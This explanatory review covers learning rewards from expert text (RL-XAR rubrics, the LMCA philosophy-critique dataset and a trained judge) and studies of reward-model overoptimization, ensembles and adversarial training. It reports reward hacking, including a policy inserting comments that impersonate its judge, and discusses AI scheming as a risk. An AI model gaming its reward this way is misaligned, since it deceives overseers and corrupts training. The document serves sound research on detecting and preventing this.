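In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), working at Meta, removed a section, such as the introduction, from well-written computer science papers and had GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 write a replacement of similar length. The same two models then judged the replacements against the originals, seeing each pair in both orders. They preferred the machine-written version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged.

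Giving the judge a rubric made the bias worse. GPT-5.6 wrote instructions for generating a rubric for each paper, and under these rubrics the machine-written version always scored higher. The rubrics tended to list claims and results that the section should mention, so they rewarded sections that summarized the whole paper and penalized the published version for omissions. No human readers compared the sections, so calling the judges wrong assumes that the published version was better.

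### RL-XAR: learning criteria from published prose

Li and colleagues turned that assumption into a training signal. Like learning from edits, their method, Reinforcement Learning from eXpert-Aligned Rubrics (RL-XAR), infers a preference nobody stated. Chakrabarty and colleagues had already taken a step in this direction. Their model had been trained only on AI paragraphs and edited versions of them, so they added 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors and gave each a score of 10 based on the author's reputation.

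RL-XAR learns written criteria instead of a numerical scorer. One round works as follows:

1. The researchers split an expert text into a context and a continuation, and the current model writes its own continuation from the same context.
2. A language model reads the context and writes a rubric of four to six weighted criteria. It follows a set of general instructions, called a meta-prompt, and does not see the expert's continuation.
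3. A judge scores both continuations on each criterion from 0 to 10. Software averages the scores and deducts points for missing the target length.
4. An optimizer, also a language model, sees where the expert scored too low relative to the machine, and rewrites the meta-prompt to widen the gap in the expert's favor. After several attempts, the researchers keep the best version.
5. The current model trains with GRPO, using scores from the new rubrics as its reward. The next round then looks for criteria on which the improved model still falls short of the expert.

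The process should stop when the optimizer can no longer find a gap between expert and machine text. In the first round on papers, the average gap on held-out examples went from −4.2 points, which favored machine text, to +2.76, which favored expert text. The new rubrics rewarded concision and keeping to the section's purpose. They also needed a capable judge. Qwen3.5-27B, a small model, still ranked machine text above expert text when it applied the learned rubrics for stories and Wikipedia articles.

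Li and colleagues also used Qwen3.5-27B as the writer, which they trained in three domains. It wrote the missing section of a paper, continued a scene from an out-of-copyright novel, or wrote a section of a Wikipedia article that editors had rated highly. The scores in the table come from GPT-5.6 applying the learned rubrics, on a scale where the expert's text scores 10.

| Domain | Before training | After RL-XAR | Best other model |
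|---|---|---|---|
| Paper sections | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 (Claude 5.5 Opus) |
| Stories | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 (Claude 5 Opus) |
| Wikipedia sections | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 (GPT-5.6) |

These scores partly measure how well the writer learned to satisfy the kind of rubric used to train it. For stories and Wikipedia, there was only one round of training, and the researchers evaluated the writer with the same kind of rubric. For papers, they used three sets of rubrics, and the table shows each model's lowest score. After the first round of training, the writer scored 11.0 on the first set, higher than the experts, but only 7.0 on the second, where the untrained model had scored 10.4. This drop was partly intended, since the second set targeted the trained writer's remaining faults, and training on both sets reversed it. On the third set, which the researchers kept out of training, the score rose from 8.4 to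 9.6, equal to that of Claude 5.5 Opus.

Human readers provided the only evidence from outside the rubrics. In blind comparisons with the untrained model, they preferred the trained model's paper sections by 16 to 2 and its stories by 19 to 1. Margins this wide are very unlikely to be due to chance. But the readers were the researchers themselves, who knew which faults their method was supposed to remove, and the paper sections they judged were from their own work. Li and colleagues describe both studies as small and preliminary. The readers did not compare the trained model with stronger models or with the experts' originals, and the researchers report no human evaluation of the Wikipedia sections.

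### The look of expert prose

A reward built to separate expert writing from machine writing will favor anything that separates them, including habits unrelated to quality. The optimizer's instructions were to look for genuine quality and not "superficial tells", but nothing enforced this. For example, the learned criteria for papers forbid an abstract to describe methods or give exact results, and a single violation should cap the score for that criterion at 5. The abstract of *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* does both, and is more informative as a result. Such a rule may correct a model that includes too much detail and still not be a sound general standard.

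The trained story writer also picked up some mannerisms of older fiction and exaggerated them.

| Feature | Human authors | Before training | After RL-XAR | RL-XAR with a style reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Paragraphs per passage | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |

The last column comes from a run in which a short program also rewarded the writer for staying close to the human figures. The rubric score was 8.2 with or without this addition, so the score had not reflected that the sentences were 10 words too long. A program can correct the features its authors think to count, but the optimizer may exploit features they did not include.

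Some evidence suggests that the rubrics measure more than whether a human wrote the text. When Li and colleagues sorted human papers by writing quality, the best ones beat GPT-5.6's sections by 1.39 points and the worst by only 0.37. Rubrics that only detected human text would have favored both groups about equally. However, the quality ratings came from Muse Spark 1.1, one of Meta's own models. The same model's ratings were also used to select the "expert" papers from which the rubrics were derived, so the rubrics may partly reflect that model's taste.

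Look and quality may also be hard to separate in a 300-word passage. The expert judges in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment preferred AI excerpts once the models had been trained on an author's complete works. If expert readers can't find a fault, it is unclear what the imitation lacks. But style is an easier target than quality. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, readers with graduate training in writing agreed more about whether a passage matched an author's style (a kappa of 0.58) than about how good it was (0.41). The objection is stronger for qualities that a short passage cannot show, such as whether a plot resolves well or whether an introduction's claims are true, and RL-XAR's story rewards covered at most the next 300 words.

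## Expert ratings of philosophical arguments

Published philosophy is harder to use as a standard than published fiction, which RL-XAR uses, because respected philosophers defend opposite conclusions. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call a question conceptual if nobody has practical access to the answer or an accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by weighing arguments. For example, the question of whether humans have free will is conceptual, unlike the question of whether a chemical causes cancer.

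The Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) dataset pairs positions with critiques meant to refute them, and experts rate the critiques. The topics include ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. The dataset had 442 positions, 951 critiques and 1,458 ratings in the September 2025 draft of the paper. By August 2026, when Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) published *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, LMCA had grown to 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings.

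### Why the experts rate critiques

Experts who disagree about a philosophical position can still agree about the quality of objections to it. If they rated the positions themselves, a reward model would mostly learn which ones they held. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most total well-being. Bob could object that it clashes with common intuitions about sacrificing one person to save several, or that it breaks down when the amounts of well-being are infinite. A utilitarian and a critic of utilitarianism can agree that both objections are reasonable, that the first is more central and that the second is harder to dispute. If Alice has limited her claim to finite cases, they can also agree that the second hardly matters.

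Cooper and colleagues have no theoretical proof that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions, but they point out that few major philosophical debates have ever ended, that both sides often accept the same arguments as important, and that textbooks mainly teach arguments. Rating a critique can still require taking a side, because the critique may simply deny a disputed premise, such as that God exists. The raters found that this caused much less disagreement than differences in how they interpreted the texts did.

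### Seven ratings for each critique

Every rating runs from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | What the expert rates |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique asserts is true |
| Clarity | How precisely a careful reader can work out what it means |
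| Dead weight | How much of the text contributes nothing to the argument |
| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one objection |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

The product of a critique's centrality and strength is the fraction by which it should reduce the confidence of someone who started out convinced. Suppose a position rests on two independent reasons. Each is 50% likely to be true, and either one would establish the conclusion, so the conclusion is 75% likely. Refuting one reason lowers that to 50%, a drop of one third, so a critique that attacks only that reason has a centrality of about 0.33.

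Raters often cannot tell whether a critique makes a weak attack on a central claim or a strong attack on a minor one. They therefore compare only the product of strength and centrality, and don't try to settle differences on each separately. The overall rating starts from this product, and the rater then adjusts it for insight, clarity and mistakes.

The rubric scores correctness separately from strength because a decisive objection is still decisive if its author adds a false aside. Language models can easily write appeals to authority, such as saying that most philosophers reject a view, and generic complaints that a position fails to justify its claims, and the rubric gives neither any credit for strength.

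### Deriving "ought" from "is"

Many philosophers hold that purely factual statements can never entail a moral one. One position in LMCA offers a supposed counterexample. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true. It follows that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, so two factual premises appear to entail a moral conclusion.

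One weak critique in the dataset is that the first premise already contains an "ought". That premise only reports a belief, so someone who thinks Bertie has no such duty can accept it. A strong critique is that the problem lies in the second premise. The argument works only if that premise implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia believes they ought to do, which is a moral claim. Three experts rated both critiques.

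| Dimension | Weak critique | Strong critique |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Correctness | 0.20, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Overall | 0.00, 0.00, 0.05 | 0.95, 1.00, 1.00 |

Claude Opus 4, a leading model in 2025, gave the weak critique an overall rating of 0.9. In its written reasoning, it described a step in the position as a well-known fallacy but did not consider whether reporting a moral belief amounts to endorsing it. Cooper and colleagues describe this as a typical failure. The two critiques open with almost the same sentence, so a judge cannot tell them apart by tone and has to follow the logic.

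### Discussion, and one main rater

A short position and critique take about 5 to 15 minutes to rate, and longer texts take more time. At ten minutes each, the 2,140 ratings amount to roughly 360 hours of expert work.

Raters work without seeing each other's ratings or the critique's source, although the source is often easy to guess. If their overall ratings differ widely, they discuss the case. A rater who overlooked something can add a new rating with an explanation, and the dataset keeps the old one.

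The team tested this process on 52 critiques. Four people rated all of them and two others rated some. The raters then spent seven or eight hours in meetings, under instructions to change a rating only because of a point about the argument, not because others disagreed. Nearly all the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. Raters converged on the strength of a critique even when they held opposite views of its conclusion. Jafari and colleagues had predicted that more joint training would mostly make psychiatrists conform. But LMCA's raters were often correcting misreadings, which they could do without giving up a principle.

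Three large disagreements remained. One was over a critique of the position that poverty doesn't reduce people's freedom, because only interference by others can do that. According to the critique, someone born without legs is just as unfree to walk as someone whose government removed their legs at birth. Emery Cooper rated the critique 0.35 overall, while the other three raters gave it between 0.70 and 0.78.

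That difference matters because Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques, and most have no other rating. One rater applies a more consistent standard than a panel would, but a judge trained on Cooper's ratings would learn a score of 0.35 for this critique, although three of four experts thought it twice as good. In Coyne's terms, her ratings are good evidence when a critique contains a logical error that any expert could confirm, but closer to a personal verdict when the critique appeals to intuition.

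Raters who scored the same critiques agreed fairly closely. Cooper and colleagues use a combined error across the dimensions, on which 0 is perfect. On 209 shared critiques, Caspar Oesterheld's ratings had an average error of 0.139 against Emery Cooper's first ratings, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5, the best model they tested. Rechecking brought Cooper's ratings closer to the group's final average in the 52-critique test, reducing the difference from 0.123 to 0.077. Elsewhere in the dataset, she rechecked the ratings that differed most from those of the strongest language models. This catches slips but misses any mistake that she and the models share. The raters are close colleagues, and the team acknowledges that different raters might have produced different results.

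### The ceiling of about 0.85

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, publishes LMCA scores for language models. A score is the Pearson correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. A model scores 100 if the two sets of ratings rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

Even a flawless judge's scores would have a correlation below 1 with the experts' ratings, because the ratings contain errors. Cooper and colleagues estimate from the agreement between raters that the highest achievable correlation is about 0.85. If each recorded rating is the critique's true quality plus unrelated noise, true quality accounts for 72% of the variation in the ratings (0.85 squared). The roughly comparable figure for a single psychiatrist in Jafari and colleagues' study was 27%. The LMCA raters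 had an easier task in one respect, because the critiques range from worthless to decisive, and large differences are easier to agree on.

A judge that scored far above 0.85 on new critiques would probably have learned the raters' habits along with their judgment. In August 2026 the best models were still well below the ceiling, and the team loosely predicted that models would start to reach it about a year later.

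### The weighted pairwise ranking error

The paper's main measure compares pairs of critiques of the same position. If the model ranks two critiques in the same order as the expert, the loss is 0. If it reverses them, the loss is the gap between the expert's two ratings, and if it rates them equally, the loss is half that gap. The losses are averaged over the pairs for each position, and then over positions.

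In this invented example, the first position has three critiques and the second has two.

| Position | Critiques | Expert's ratings | Model's ratings | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.8 and 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | A and C | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.8 and 0.6 | 0 |
| 1 | B and C | 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.3 and 0.6 | 0.40 |
| 2 | D and E | 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.05 |

The average is 0.133 for the first position and 0.05 for the second, so the model's error is 0.092. Because of the weighting by the gap, a mistake about B and C adds far more to the error than failing to separate D from E, where the expert's own preference might be noise.

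On the 2025 version of LMCA, random ratings had an error of 0.173 and GPT-5's ratings had an error of 0.080. Random ratings incur half of each pair's gap as error on average, so a judge that reversed every pair would have the maximum error, about 0.35. GPT-5's error was 23% of that maximum.

Among simpler measures, squared error can favor a cautious judge that gives every critique the same rating. The average overall rating in LMCA is a little above 0.3, and only a few leading models had a lower squared error than a program that always answers with that average. The ranking error avoids this problem, but like accuracy on preference pairs, it ignores how far apart the model's own ratings are, which matters in reinforcement learning.

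### Reading a rating from ten digits

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a 2026 post by the LMCA team, describes a first step toward building a reward model from the ratings. Language models had previously rated LMCA critiques by writing out their reasoning, and their ratings were averaged over several attempts per critique to reduce random variation. This method takes a lot of compute. It is also hard to train, because experts would have to write example reasoning for every critique and LMCA contains few comments.

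*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) instead prompts Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model of moderate size, for a single digit from 0 to 9. A language model computes a probability for every possible token before it produces one. The paper takes the probabilities of the ten digits, rescales them to sum to 1, and averages the digits weighted by these probabilities. If the model gives 10% to 6, 60% to 7 and 30% to 8, the rating is 7.2, or 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the model does not have to generate any text, the same critique always receives the same rating. This method turns a general language model into a scalar judge without replacing its last layer.

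Skipping the written reasoning raised the untrained Qwen model's ranking error only slightly, from 0.100 to 0.108 with the digit method. Claude Opus 4.8's probabilities aren't available, so the team approximated the method by averaging eight quick numerical answers. This gave an error of 0.065, compared with 0.050 with reasoning.

Training used the experts' ratings as targets. The team could have penalized the distance between the average digit and the expert's rating, but a model can get the average right for bad reasons. Half its probability on 0 and half on 9 gives 4.5, although such a model treats the critique as either worthless or perfect. The target is therefore a whole distribution, a bell-shaped Gaussian curve centered on the expert's rating μ:

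target probability of digit k ∝ e^(−(k − μ)² / 2σ²)

Here σ sets the width of the curve. With μ at 7 and σ at 1, the target probabilities are 40% for 7, 24% each for 6 and 8, and 5% each for 5 and 9. The loss is the cross-entropy between this target and the model's probabilities. The penalty for a near miss is small, which suits uncertain ratings.

The team split the data into training and test sets in five different ways and trained one judge on each training set, with three passes through the critiques. All five judges had lower error on their test critiques than the untrained model. Training closed about half the gap to Opus 4.8, and the judges often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5.

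Three passes were too few. In a follow-up on the fourth split, the team trained for twelve passes on 262 critiques instead of 343, so it could set some aside for validation.

| Judge | Ranking error, English | Ranking error, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.111 | 0.098 |
| After 3 passes | 0.076 | 0.084 |
| After 12 passes | 0.053 | 0.055 |

Longer training cut the English error by more than half. The judge also fitted its training ratings almost perfectly, which often indicates memorization, but its error on new critiques fell too. The exact figure could be partly due to luck, since it comes from a single run on one split. Even so, a few hundred ratings from a careful expert had a large effect, far fewer than the more than 40,000 comparisons in HelpSteer3.

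### Philosophy or style?

Cooper and colleagues warn that the critiques in LMCA written by language models are disproportionately weak, while the long ones they wrote themselves, in a distinctive style, are almost always strong. They suspect that a model could score well just by picking up on such differences, without following the arguments.

The trained judge improved most where this shortcut would help. On one test split, the team looked at critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower.

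| Author of the worthless critique | Number | Average score before training | Scored 0.9 or more before training | Scored 0.9 or more after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Human | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The 29% probably overstates how often the untrained model overrates ordinary machine-written critiques. Other models had filtered these critiques before they entered LMCA, and the team deliberately added some that judges had overrated. The fall to zero may also be partly an artifact of the training targets. A Gaussian target near the top of the scale can spread only downward, so with a σ of 2 the target for a perfect critique would average 0.86, and a well-trained judge would rarely give anything 0.9. The ranking errors are better evidence of improvement, because lowering every score leaves the order unchanged.

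The team then tested the judges on reworded critiques and on Mandarin translations. The judges still beat the untrained model on the reworded critiques, so they had not simply memorized phrases. Results on the translations were mixed, with the trained judge doing worse than the untrained model on two of the five splits. The team suspects that this was partly because training stopped early. Its only longer run used a split other than those two, where the judge had already improved in Mandarin after three passes and improved further after twelve.

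These tests rule out only the crudest shortcuts. The untrained model's ratings also barely changed when the team reworded the critiques, yet that model gave high scores to worthless ones. A model can therefore give stable ratings and still judge badly. Length, the number of separate objections and a habit of raising vague complications can all survive a paraphrase, and even a translation. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* acknowledges that such superficial cues could remain. A more direct test would measure the ranking error on pairs from the same source, such as two machine-written critiques of similar length.

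A source shortcut that acts as a fixed penalty for machine writing would do no direct harm in reinforcement learning, because the policy writes all the answers to a prompt and the penalty would cancel out of the advantages. The judge would still be less useful as a reward than its test results imply, since part of its skill would be telling human writing from machine writing. Cues that vary between answers are more dangerous. For example, if the judge has learned to favor long critiques in the researchers' style, the policy can imitate that style.

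### The case for an alignment reward

The LMCA team wants such a reward because of AI safety. Cooper and colleagues argue that AI systems may eventually do most of the work of reducing AI risks, so it matters how soon they can do it relative to when they acquire dangerous abilities. Much of that work can't be checked by experiment or proof, and models tend to be weaker at it because current training depends on reliable feedback. Expert ratings could supply some of the missing feedback, including for models that write alignment research plans. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith (2026) also treats philosophical skill as part of the alignment problem, on the grounds that AI systems will meet philosophical questions that people can't answer for them.

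Anthropic's job advertisement *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* offers philosophers, lawyers, economists and others $100,000 to $167,000 for four months of work. Their duties include designing evaluations and reinforcement learning environments in their fields.

In *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* (November 2026), the forum writer williawa argues that current AI systems are already somewhat misaligned, and that their weakness at conceptual reasoning is a large part of what prevents scheming, in which a system hides its aims from its developers while pursuing them. Strengthening that ability could therefore produce coherent schemers sooner. Supporters of the research acknowledge this risk but expect the benefits to safety work to outweigh it. LMCA scores can't settle the question because they measure how well a model judges arguments, not what it does with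 that ability. The objection applies less to a separate judge that helps researchers sort through arguments than to a policy trained to argue well.

### Training against the judge

LMCA has a procedure for scoring new critiques, in which a language model reads the rubric and the rated critiques of the same position, then rates the new one. Cooper and colleagues find these ratings fairly accurate. The obvious next experiment is to reward a policy for writing critiques that this model rates highly.

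Nobody had used the fine-tuned judge as a training reward when *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* appeared, and there seems to have been no public attempt by early December 2026. The team expects reward hacking to be a major difficulty, and a related experiment in mathematics supports this. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a policy earned reward by convincing a language model that its solutions were correct, and the reward kept rising as accuracy fell. The policy used authoritative language, declared problems flawed and inserted comments that impersonated the judge.

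LMCA's rubric gives no credit for an authoritative tone, but this protects the reward only if the judge applies the rubric correctly to critiques unlike those it trained on. In the mathematics experiment, adding an opponent to debate the policy kept the judge's accuracy stable. Debate may be harder to use in philosophy, where an argument can be so tangled that neither an opponent nor a judge can find the flaw. Cooper and colleagues included the clarity rating partly for this reason. The mathematicians' answer key also made the decline in the judge's accuracy visible. Without one, detecting the same decline in philosophy would require experts to rate new critiques throughout training, at 5 to 15 minutes each.

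## How quality rises and then falls under optimization

Tracking a policy's true quality throughout training takes an impractical amount of expert time. By the usual statistical standards, detecting that readers prefer one policy's answers 55% of the time rather than 50% requires about 780 comparisons. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators needed about seven minutes to compare two long answers, so measuring quality at a single point in training would take roughly 90 hours of reading.

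### A large reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by replacing human judges with a reward model. They used a 6-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, and defined true quality as the score it gave. This "gold" model labeled pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and scored the same answers with the gold model. Gold scores cost almost nothing, so they could measure true quality as often as they liked.

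Both scores rose at first, but then the gold score leveled off and fell while the proxy's score kept climbing. People had noticed this pattern before, but nobody had measured it carefully. The design has since become standard. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that nearly all earlier studies of overoptimization used it, because human evaluation is expensive and too slow to keep up with a training run.

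### The fitted curve

For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that this formula fitted the gold scores well:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and log is the natural logarithm. R is the gain in gold score over the starting model, in standard deviations. The constants α and β are fitted to data (this β is not the coefficient on the KL penalty in the training objective). A higher α makes quality rise faster, and a higher β makes it start to fall sooner.

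Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.5.

| KL divergence | d | True quality, R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 |
| 25 | 5.00 | 0.98 |
| 55 | 7.39 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 10.00 | −1.51 |

The slope of the curve is α − β − β log d, which is zero at the peak, where log d = α/β − 1. In this example, log d is 1 at the peak, so d is e (about 2.72) and the KL divergence is e² (about 7.4). Quality returns to its starting level when log d = α/β. That ratio is 2 here, so the KL divergence is e⁴ (about 55). Beyond that point, the policy is worse than it was before training.

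The top of the curve is fairly flat. In the example, quality stays within 5% of its peak between KL divergences of about 4 and 13, so a developer doesn't have to stop at exactly the right moment. But the decline doesn't take many training steps. Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Under the formula, quality returns to its starting level when d reaches e (about 2.7) times its value at the peak. A run that peaks at step 100 would therefore lose all its gains by about step 270.

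Gao and colleagues chose the formula by trying several and keeping the one that fitted best. It cannot be right at the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested it on methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, with GPT-4 judging the quality of summaries. They found the same rise and fall, even though these methods use no separate reward model. The formula fitted well, but so did a simple quadratic in d, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact equation.

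Random error in the proxy can explain why gains are smaller than the proxy's scores indicate, but not why quality falls. If true quality accounts for 72% of the variation in a proxy's scores and independent noise for the rest, an answer that scores 2 points above average should be about 1.4 points above average in true quality. Choosing answers with higher scores therefore still improves quality on average, at least when both quality and noise follow a bell curve. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extrapolation. A feature such as length may correlate with quality in the training data but not in the far longer answers that the policy learns to write.

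Their experiments also cast doubt on the KL penalty as a remedy. The penalty kept the policy from moving as far, but it didn't raise the gold score at any given KL divergence, so its effect resembled that of stopping early. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

### Choosing the best of n answers

When Chakrabarty and colleagues' writing-quality model picked the best of 20 revisions, it performed what researchers call best-of-n selection, with n = 20. For this method, the KL divergence has a simple formula, which Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, treat as an upper bound:

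KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

It gives about 2 for n = 20, 6 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. Because it grows with the logarithm of n, moving far from the starting model takes an enormous number of samples. Gao and colleagues fitted a separate curve for this method:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

They chose this form using data up to n = 1,000, then used it to predict the results up to n = 60,000, which is a stronger test than fitting it after seeing those results. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the peak comes at d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 samples. Selecting from 20 samples already yields about 80% of the maximum gain. Selecting from so few samples usually avoids the decline, though it can still occasionally choose a bad answer.

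Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n selection to raise quality by the same amount, and also to lower it again. Selection searches close to the starting model, while each step of reinforcement learning starts where the previous one ended. A KL divergence of 7 therefore doesn't mean the same thing for both methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

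Quality also rises and then falls when it is measured against an answer key, so the pattern is not just a product of using one model to imitate another. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose and then fell as the number of candidate answers grew. With a more cautious selection rule, accuracy kept improving.

### Larger reward models and more comparisons

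With larger proxies, quality kept rising through more optimization. In reinforcement learning, α stayed nearly constant as the proxy grew, while β fell smoothly. In the earlier example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 would move the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20 and raise the maximum gain from 1.36 to 1.79. A larger policy started out better and gained less, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

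More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on 2,000 comparisons four times lowered the average loss on new pairs only from 0.686 to 0.684 (guessing gives 0.693). Training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. The threshold probably depends on what the model can already do. The LMCA team needed ratings of only 262 critiques, but its judge started as a capable modern language model.

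Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The argument treats training as picking the best answer from a set. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and they contain no information about any others. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 answers is at most about 3.7 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million is at most about 5.3. A thousand times as many answers raises the limit by only 41%. The allowed KL divergence, K, imposes a similar limit, and the lower of the two applies. Once K is larger than about log M, the comparisons provide no more information to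 guide optimization.

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy and error-free labels, the predicted form, the square root of log M, explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality. Log M without the square root explained nearly as much, 99.0%, while growth in proportion to M explained 57%. The predicted form's advantage was clearer with the larger proxies. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, it explained around 95% of the variation.

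The law predicts how high quality can peak, but not how steeply it falls afterward. The experiments used best-of-n selection and a method that reweights existing answers to approximate a trained policy, rather than reinforcement learning. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, far more than a panel of experts would provide. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

If the law does hold for experts, going from 1,000 to 10,000 expert comparisons would increase the square root of log M by only about 15%. A small dataset could therefore provide much of the available benefit, but buying more labels would be a slow way to improve a policy, and the money might be better spent on more careful labels. The law also assumes that the labels reflect true quality apart from random noise. If the experts share a mistaken preference, more comparisons would only make the reward model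 learn that preference more reliably.

### Ensembles

Developers can also try to make the reward model harder to exploit, for example by training several reward models and combining their scores, in the hope that they make different mistakes. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data, changing only the random starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a constant times the variance, which penalizes disagreement among the models.

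In this invented example, one reward model has learned to overrate padding, and the constant is 0.5.

| Reply | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded | 3.0, 1.0, 1.0, 0.5, 0.0 | 1.10 | 0.0 | 0.58 |
| Concise | 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.7 | 0.89 |

The mean still favors the padded reply, because one large error outweighs four reasonable scores. The other two rules favor the concise one.

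Coste and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and in some runs reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 candidates, quality fell with the mean when the labels were noisy, but did not fall under either cautious rule. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization on their own and prevented it when combined with a small KL penalty. Preventing it with a single reward model required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final quality.

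Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models from scratch, changing only the random seed, and made five reward models from each. Although all 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, optimizing against one often produced outputs that the others scored differently, especially those with a different pretrained model. For summaries and helpful replies, two reward models with different pretraining ranked different responses first among the same 16 candidates more than half the time.

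Ensembles built from different pretrained models worked better than ensembles built from a single one, which Coste and colleagues had used. A larger reward model rated the chosen summaries above the starting model's in 85.3% of cases when a single reward model was used, 87.3% with a shared-pretraining ensemble and 90% with a mixed one. The members of mixed ensembles still had some errors in common. In the preference data for helpful replies, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, the policy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which reduced the opportunities for error.

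None of the combining rules can correct an error that every member makes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) makes this point mathematically. As an ensemble grows, independent errors cancel out, but if its members share a bias, the policy follows the biased average. Members trained on one set of expert labels are likely to share a bias. If psychologists slightly overrate replies that repeat the client's words, all five reward models will learn to do the same, and their agreement will make the inflated scores look reliable.

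### Searching for the reward model's mistakes

Adversarial training is meant to expose a reward model's mistakes before the policy learns to exploit them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a policy to write answers that one reward model scored highly and another scored very low. They paired each of these answers with an ordinary answer, labeled the ordinary one as better, added about 1,000 such pairs to the training data, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack stopped working. Baldo and colleagues similarly retrained on their counseling policy's tricks, but only after those tricks had appeared in an actual training run.

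The attack exposed crude mistakes in some of the best reward models of the time. One gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and a third to text without punctuation.

With the hardened reward model, policies kept improving for two to three times as many steps as in ordinary training, but their peak quality was only slightly higher. The main benefit was that training could run longer before quality fell. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%, too small a change to reveal the gain in robustness. The procedure took three times as much computation as ordinary training. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made results worse, perhaps because the pairs were too similar to each other.

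Bukharin and colleagues also examined whether disagreement between reward models indicates a poor answer, as penalizing it assumes. The gap between two reward models' scores had almost no correlation with quality among ordinary answers (−0.05), but a strong negative correlation among adversarial ones (−0.70). Disagreement is therefore useful for detecting bizarre answers, but penalizing it adds noise to the reward for normal ones.

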